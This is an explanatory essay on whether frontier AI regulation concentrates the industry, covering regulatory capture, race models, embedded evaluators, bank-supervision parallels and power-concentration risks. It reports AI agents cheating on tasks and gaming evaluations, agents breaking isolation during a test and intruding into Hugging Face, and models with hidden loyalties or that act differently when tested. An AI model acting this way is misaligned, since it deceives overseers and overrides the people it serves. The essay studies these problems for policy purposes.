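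This is a conceptual argument, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Anthropic's point may also have been correct, since a detailed rule based on poor tests could waste money without making anyone safer. In their other example, the benefit to particular companies is clearer. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Those exceptions would have helped both Meta and small open-weight developers.

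Industry dominates public comments on AI regulation less than one might expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material through comments alone. But anyone can read a public comment, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about private meetings. Tran and colleagues also caution, citing earlier work, that a rule matching a group's wishes doesn't prove the group captured it.

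In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Dickinson makes a more general case for expecting capture, arguing that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches incumbents. A few companies gain from a badly designed rule, while the losses are spread thinly over everyone else, so those companies lobby harder. Dickinson would rely instead on older, general laws against fraud and injury, which AI companies did not write. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf raises a similar worry about the capture of safety rules in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025).

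His reasoning explains well why companies have so much say over the details, but it doesn't establish which way they will push, because a company can spend the same lobbying budget on weakening a rule that binds it. Lobbying on the frontier laws mostly weakened them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is also sceptical of a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades.

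The same paper presents lobbying by other industries as a greater concern. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose income to AI, and they know how to lobby. If lawyers persuaded a state to ban AI systems from giving legal advice, they would be the bootleggers, and people worried about bad advice would be the Baptists. OpenAI would lose some customers, while a start-up that sold only legal advice would lose its whole business.

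## Are a few large developers easier to oversee than many?

If safety rules left frontier AI with fewer developers, some people would count that as a benefit, because a government can watch three companies more closely than thirty and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. They would also argue that large developers can afford safety staff and tests that small ones can't, that companies with fewer rivals feel less pressure to cut corners, and that a small group can agree on limits more easily than a large one.

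Fewer developers are easier to oversee partly because there is less to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test each frontier model before release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the center's staffing. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

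But much of the work of oversight depends on the number of models, and a few companies can release many. The security start-up Gray Swan publishes a safety report on each model it tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists five new models from Google and OpenAI alone between November 10 and 18, 2026.

The premise that a few companies can agree more easily than many also has some support. Five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while 50 form 1,225. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of several large rivals backed him within hours, though that doesn't show how well they have kept their promises.

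### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the premise about cutting corners mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity towards one another.

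In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

1. All teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
3. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ.
4. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n.
5. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost. This gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more.

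Extra teams reduce safety because each one will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. Adding teams makes that lead smaller on average.

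The table applies the formulas with e = 1, meaning a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher µ means ability matters more than risk-taking.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

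More teams usually mean more danger, except in the middle row, where going from two teams to five lowers the risk when µ is 10. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The bottom row is closest to today's industry, since anyone can look up how the leading AI models rank. It is also the most dangerous row in the table, which weakens the case for more disclosure by developers. However, the model covers only information about capability. Publishing safety failures could make developers more careful, because customers would see the failures.

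Several of the model's assumptions don't fit AI companies well. It has one race, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real developers release new systems every few months, so they have a reputation to protect, and a trailing developer's AI can also do harm. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. An agent that deletes a customer's files, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. The model gives a decent reason to expect close rivals to take more risks, but its percentages aren't forecasts.

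Competition can also make companies safer. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a rival's good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence because Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, but the effect he describes requires rivals.

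*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer supplies a model to several competing businesses. Each business has a reason to invest in safety, because fewer accidents lower its costs and help it get ahead of the others. The supplier may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. This result is theoretical and covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, but it's still a reason to doubt that a developer without rivals would be careful. In the same analysis, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

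### Do the largest developers make the safest models?

One of Gray Swan's tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
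|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's parent company is far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it made the model that cheated most. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than the gap between most companies. Nvidia is also very large, and its open-weight model was among the worst, along with those of the much smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version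 of a TechCrunch story.

So a developer's size is a poor guide to how its models behave. Money probably helps, since testing is expensive, but companies can choose to spend it on other things. The results can't show how a regulated market of many small developers would compare, because nearly all the tested models come from companies with at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ much from Gemini 4 Neon. The rankings also depend on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent. In July, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios'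 *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Both models are older than the companies' best ones in the table.

Cheating by models also makes inspectors' jobs harder. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model that finds a loophole in a test can appear to have an ability it lacks. The institute found cheating in all of its capability tests. Skilled people have to read through what the model did before trusting the score, whether the developer is large or small.

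### Inspectors inside the companies

A test of a finished model can miss what happened while the company was building it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check just before release could not have caught the incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

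The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In *send them in*, Leicht wants a few evaluators in each developer's internal chats, logs and cafeteria at all times, because a decision about how to set up a training run can matter more than anything a later test finds. Each additional company would need its own evaluators, which is the best argument for having few companies.

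In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The small group of developers that promised this access did so quickly, but within ten weeks OpenAI had agreed to a weaker arrangement.

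Outsiders with access have already produced substantive criticism. Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw material that the public could not, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. However, METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its conclusion.

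Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's review is evidence that it does not only flatter Anthropic, but Gyges is right that a check the company can cancel is weak.

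More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks developers to use several evaluators and give them full control over what they publish. Under its conditions, no evaluator should belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. These conditions are harder to meet when evaluators have few possible clients. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. If it lost a large customer over a bad result, there would be few others it could sell to.

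### What regulators need from the companies

Regulators depend on developers for information too. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, to the EU's AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The law's unclear definition of a reportable incident may be part of the reason. A clearer definition would help regardless of the number of developers.

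Staffing oversight is harder when the industry is small and rich. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills and works at the next desk for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the company or its funders match the salary, the evaluator depends on their money. A government could pay evaluators well out of a fee on all developers and bar them, for a year or two, from joining any company they had inspected. But with only three developers, the ban would cover much of the job market, and fewer good people would apply to be evaluators.

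Governments also use these companies' models. An agency that relies on one developer for its cyberdefence would hesitate to order that developer to switch its model off. The order would be easier to give if there were more suppliers and the agency could quickly move its work to another model.

### Bank supervision since 2008

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside the bank's employees. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Bank supervision shows that legal force is necessary but not always enough.

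Federal examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Citigroup, one of those banks, then needed $45 billion from the government. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and ran yearly stress tests to see whether each bank could survive a severe recession. The main capital ratio at the largest banks more than doubled between 2009 and 2016. In the banking panic of 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and two other large regional banks failed, but the eight American banks that regulators consider most important to world finance all survived. Silicon Valley Bank had faced lighter rules because it was smaller. This is fairly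 good evidence that close supervision can make a few very large companies less likely to fail, though depositors also moved money to the biggest banks because they expected the government to rescue those banks.

Supervisors did worse at catching misconduct. By 2010, examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices. The public learned the scale of the problem in 2016, when the bank admitted that employees had opened as many as 2 million accounts that customers might not have authorized. The examiners' agency later judged its own oversight of these practices untimely and ineffective.

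Switzerland had only two giant banks to supervise, and one of them, Credit Suisse, still collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had no power to fine banks. The government arranged for the other, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse, so the country now has one giant bank whose failure could severely damage its economy.

AI inspectors also have no measure as useful as a bank's capital ratio, which examiners can use to estimate roughly how large a loss the bank could absorb. Nobody knows what score on a safety test would show that a model is safe to release, and some models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

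Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the American organisation through which securities brokers regulate themselves. Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its work. Without such an agency behind it, an AI version would be closer to a private industry association.

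### Too important to punish

In 2012, HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money laundering charges and avoided prosecution. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the economy.

AI regulators could face the same problem. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 minutes. Forcing a company to withdraw a model is a heavier penalty, but it cuts off every customer who relies on that model. The government did this to Anthropic in June, so the leading developers aren't yet too important to penalize. But as Ramzanali and Lenhart note, it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks through informal negotiation, which left outsiders unable to judge whether the companies had fixed anything.

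A penalty between a small fine and a shutdown would help regulators oversee large developers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and kept the limit in place until 2025. Customers kept their accounts, but shareholders lost years of growth. An AI regulator could stop a developer from signing up new business customers or starting larger training runs until the developer had fixed a problem.

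### Shared flaws and models nobody supervises

When most people use the same model, one flaw can affect most of them at once. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance each year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. If one developer serves half of all users, there is a 5% chance that its flaw affects at least half of them. If ten developers each serve a tenth of users and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least half of users are affected is less than 1 in 10,000. The average number of users affected each year is the same in both cases, but a failure that affects half of them at once is far more likely with one dominant developer.

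Different developers' AI models probably share some flaws, because developers use similar methods and some train their models on the output of one another's. Having ten developers would therefore offer less protection than the example suggests. A single dominant developer also has the advantage that one repair protects everyone.

Open-weight models also weaken the case for concentration, because even close supervision of the five leading developers gives inspectors no influence over a model that people have already downloaded. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so supervising the leaders gives a short warning of what everyone will soon be able to do. Defenders can use that time to fix software, but supervision can't stop those abilities from spreading.

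### How few is few enough?

Having few developers helps oversight most with dangers that arise inside frontier companies, such as an agent that escapes during training. Only those companies have the newest models, so inspectors with a legal right of entry could cover everywhere the danger exists. Having few developers helps much less with harms from models that others can copy within months, and it can do harm if inspectors need a company's permission to stay.

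The cost of inspection is a poor reason to want fewer frontier developers. Twenty inspectors per company, at $400,000 each, would cost $80 million a year for ten companies, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day. Finding those 200 qualified people would be harder than paying them. Finding 1,000 for fifty companies might be impossible for now, but the frontier has never had anything like fifty developers. If a government can already inspect five developers, losing two would save it only 40 inspectors and leave it fewer companies to compare with each other.

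## Does a concentrated frontier put too much power in few hands?

A company that dominates an ordinary market can overcharge its customers, but it still needs thousands of employees and has to obey the courts. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could let a company's leaders, or a government acting through a company, escape these limits. The result would be power concentration, in which courts, voters, markets and rivals can no longer check a small group's control over others.

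Today a large undertaking needs many people's cooperation. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Those people can resign, talk to a journalist or refuse an illegal order. A leader whose workforce was mostly AI systems would have far fewer people to persuade. AI can't yet replace an army or a civil service, so this is a worry about future systems.

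### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country: systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The number of developers affects each differently.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state instead of the law. Having more developers does little to prevent this, because the government decides whom its systems obey and can change suppliers. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails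 loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement could still allow surveillance of US citizens. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government would have found its refusal harder to get around, but would also have had more reason to take over the company.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect. Someone with access to a model's training could make it serve one person while it appears to behave normally. If the model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Rival developers would help because they have a reason to expose such a flaw and employ people who know how to find it.

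Buying from several suppliers could make secret loyalties more or less dangerous to an army, depending on how much of the force a plotter needs. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of selling the army systems with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, a plotter has a 2% chance of controlling the whole force. If three suppliers each provide a third and a plotter needs two-thirds, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and lower still if the loyalties serve different people. But if one-third is enough, the chance rises to about 6%, because any of the three suppliers could be compromised. A third might be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

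Exclusive access depends most on competition, but the size of the leader's advantage matters more than the number of developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. She worries that the leader could pull away once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose a developer with a three-month lead automates its research and then progresses ten times faster. By the time its closest rival automates its own research, the leader will have made 30 months of progress at today's pace. Amodei's June policy essay compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If that is roughly right, having five developers would offer little protection while the leader kept such an advantage.

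A government may be a greater danger than a company. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people gains control of humanity's future, if superintelligence is built this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving company leaders alone account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These are mostly gut estimates, but the reason for the low company figure is convincing as long as the government can see what the company is doing.

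### One project or several?

The most concentrated frontier possible would have only one project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every mental task (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, and accepts that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman wants to take AI away from "oligarchs".

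Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and others, 2024) examines the case for a single project. The clearest benefit is that the project would have no Western rival to race against, and so less reason to neglect safety. But teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could slow a race between several companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to expose one another's failures.

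The effect on a race with China is less clear. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American project's work. A single project would have fewer systems to protect but would be a more valuable target.

The main drawback of a single project is unchecked power. The project would have no competitor with the skill to expose abuse and no commercial reason to sell its best models, and it would work closely with one president. The law could require it to share its models and accept outside oversight, but Forethought notes that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to remove. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it considers the question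 very uncertain.

Critics reply that Forethought gives too little weight to accidents. If any project could lose control of its AI and cause a global disaster, every additional project adds to the danger. If each of five independent projects has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Assuming a power grab would be equally bad, merging the five into one would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a power grab by more than about 18 percentage points. The real difference in disaster risk is probably smaller, because developers are likely to share flaws, so their risks aren't independent.

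Much of this disagreement is about how likely AI systems are to escape control. The researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, but someone who put it at 50% could reasonably prefer a single project. Some critics also think a single project would be much slower, which they see as an advantage because it would leave more time for safety research. That would help only if the people in charge used the time well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

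A survey offers some support for regulating several developers instead of merging them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With practical, cost-effective safety efforts, the estimated chance of such harm from racing between developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%, while the estimate for power centralization fell only from 18% to 11%. The experts seem to think that ordinary policy can reduce racing without a merger, and that concentrated power is harder to undo.

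However, the survey wasn't mainly about coups. Its category for power centralization included unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also can't tell whether experts think the risks with the largest drops are easier to fix or expect existing efforts to reduce them. Different experts may also have imagined different policies.

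Having dozens of frontier developers would make it harder for one to dominate, but it would also add to race pressure and give more people access to dangerous models. Forethought suggests ways to limit the leader's power even with only a few developers. Governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its strongest one. Either rule would reduce the leader's advantage without anyone having to finance a new frontier company.

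Several governments could also run one project together, so that no single president controlled it. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any of its members. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could grow into a world government. It recommends a coalition of democracies with fixed votes for each country and a founding agreement that expires.

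### Who can use the strongest models?

Even if a country has five frontier developers, their employees may be the only people who can use the best models. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

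The sources are anonymous and don't say how large the gap is, but public results also suggest one exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The gap isn't always so large. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

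Companies also limit what outsiders can do with models they have released. In June, Anthropic's researchers were using Fable to automate much of their work, but the company blocked everyone else from using it for frontier AI development, as Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* explains. Anthropic hid the restriction from users and disclosed it only after widespread anger. It said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead. The restriction, which no law required, also made it harder for competitors to catch up.

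OpenAI had a more obvious safety reason in September, when it planned to limit its Astra model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Criminals could do a lot of damage with such abilities, but the limit would also leave a small group with a tool nobody else had.

Competition normally pushes companies to sell their best products, but these examples show that close competition between OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't always have that effect. Still, a company with no rival would have even less reason to share its best products.

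A safety law can widen the gap by accident. If a developer has to wait for permission to release a model but can use it internally in the meantime, the law keeps the model only from the public. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a 30-day review would give the developer what is now 300 days' worth of progress with a model nobody else could use. Amodei's November plan partly avoids this, because it would also restrict training and research inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason for the law to cover internal use.

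### Can rivals or institutions keep power in check?

Strong rivals can check one another by testing each other's models, hiring unhappy employees and giving customers an alternative. They are a weaker check on a government that can put pressure on all of them. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge with President Trump. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. In June, Trump had proposed that the government take shares in AI companies. Transformer reports that at least a dozen Republican congressional offices opposed the proposal. Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

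Some people would rely more on institutions. In an August exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei disputed that the choice is between regulation that concentrates power and a free market that spreads it. He compared regulation to the courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, and that publishing model weights only shifts power towards whoever owns the most chips.

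The comparison with courts holds only for a regulator that has clear rules, gives its reasons and allows appeals. Officials had no formal test when they restricted Anthropic's models in June, so that episode gave power to particular people rather than to a fair process. Amodei also overstates how much California's SB 53 spares challengers. He says it completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but its lighter duties still apply to those that pass the compute threshold.

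Open-weight models would give many more people access, and no company could later take it away. This also means a developer can't stop a terrorist from using a model after publishing it, as Amodei argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Restrictions based on this argument could prevent misuse but would also protect Anthropic's sales.

As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests that developers share their strongest capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. Auditors could then look for hidden loyalties with tools as good as the company's own, while the public would have to wait for access until safeguards improved.

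### How much of the danger does regulation add?

The frontier safety laws now in force probably add very little to the concentration of frontier AI development. High computing costs had already concentrated it when the first of these laws took effect, and complying costs the leading developers a tiny share of their budgets. A market crash could concentrate it more than the laws do. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust like the railroad busts.

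A rough calculation, using nonplus's estimates and otherwise invented numbers, shows how much the type of rule matters. Suppose losing one of five frontier developers would raise the risk posed by company leaders acting alone from 8% to 10%, and reporting and audit laws have a 5% chance of causing that loss. The laws would then add 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Suppose another 5 points of the total depend on an elected leader controlling a domestic AI company. If a broad power to block models made that outcome a tenth more likely, it would add 0.5 points, five times the earlier figure. Both figures could be far off, but giving officials wide discretion seems more dangerous than requiring paperwork. 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

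Other rules would directly reduce the danger.

| Rule | What it makes harder | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models | Building a large lead in secret | California requires risk summaries from large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Hiding a loyalty in a model | In force in California for catastrophic risks |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Putting a compromised model into government | Not specifically required by the American frontier laws |
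| Ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons | Using armed systems against citizens | Proposed by Amodei |
| Right to AI as capable as the government's | Overpowering people in legal disputes | Proposed by Amodei |

California's summaries go to the state, so they would do little to warn the public if officials were part of the problem. Companies would warn the public better by publishing a short statement of how far their internal models exceed their released ones. The statement could leave out technical details that a competitor or hostile government might use.

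The whistleblower rule has a different gap, because it covers only warnings of catastrophic risk, which California defines by the deaths, injuries or damage that a single incident could cause. An engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the company's chief executive might struggle to show that this was a catastrophic risk. Legislators could add hidden loyalties to the definition, which would cost an honest start-up almost nothing.

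Limits on government use of AI don't burden small developers either, because those limits apply to the government. Amodei's June essay proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. It also proposes barring agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies for domestic surveillance. Under its proposed right to equal AI, a person facing government legal action could use a model at least as capable as the one the government used in the case. That right could conflict with safety limits on the strongest models, but a court could give the person's lawyer supervised access.

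These protections have to be in place early, because a leader who already controls the army's AI systems can ignore a court. Protections inside companies also have to be in place early. The essay calls for more separation of power within AI companies and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A law could require every frontier developer to have more than one person approve changes to the values it trains into its models, and to keep records that an outside auditor can inspect.
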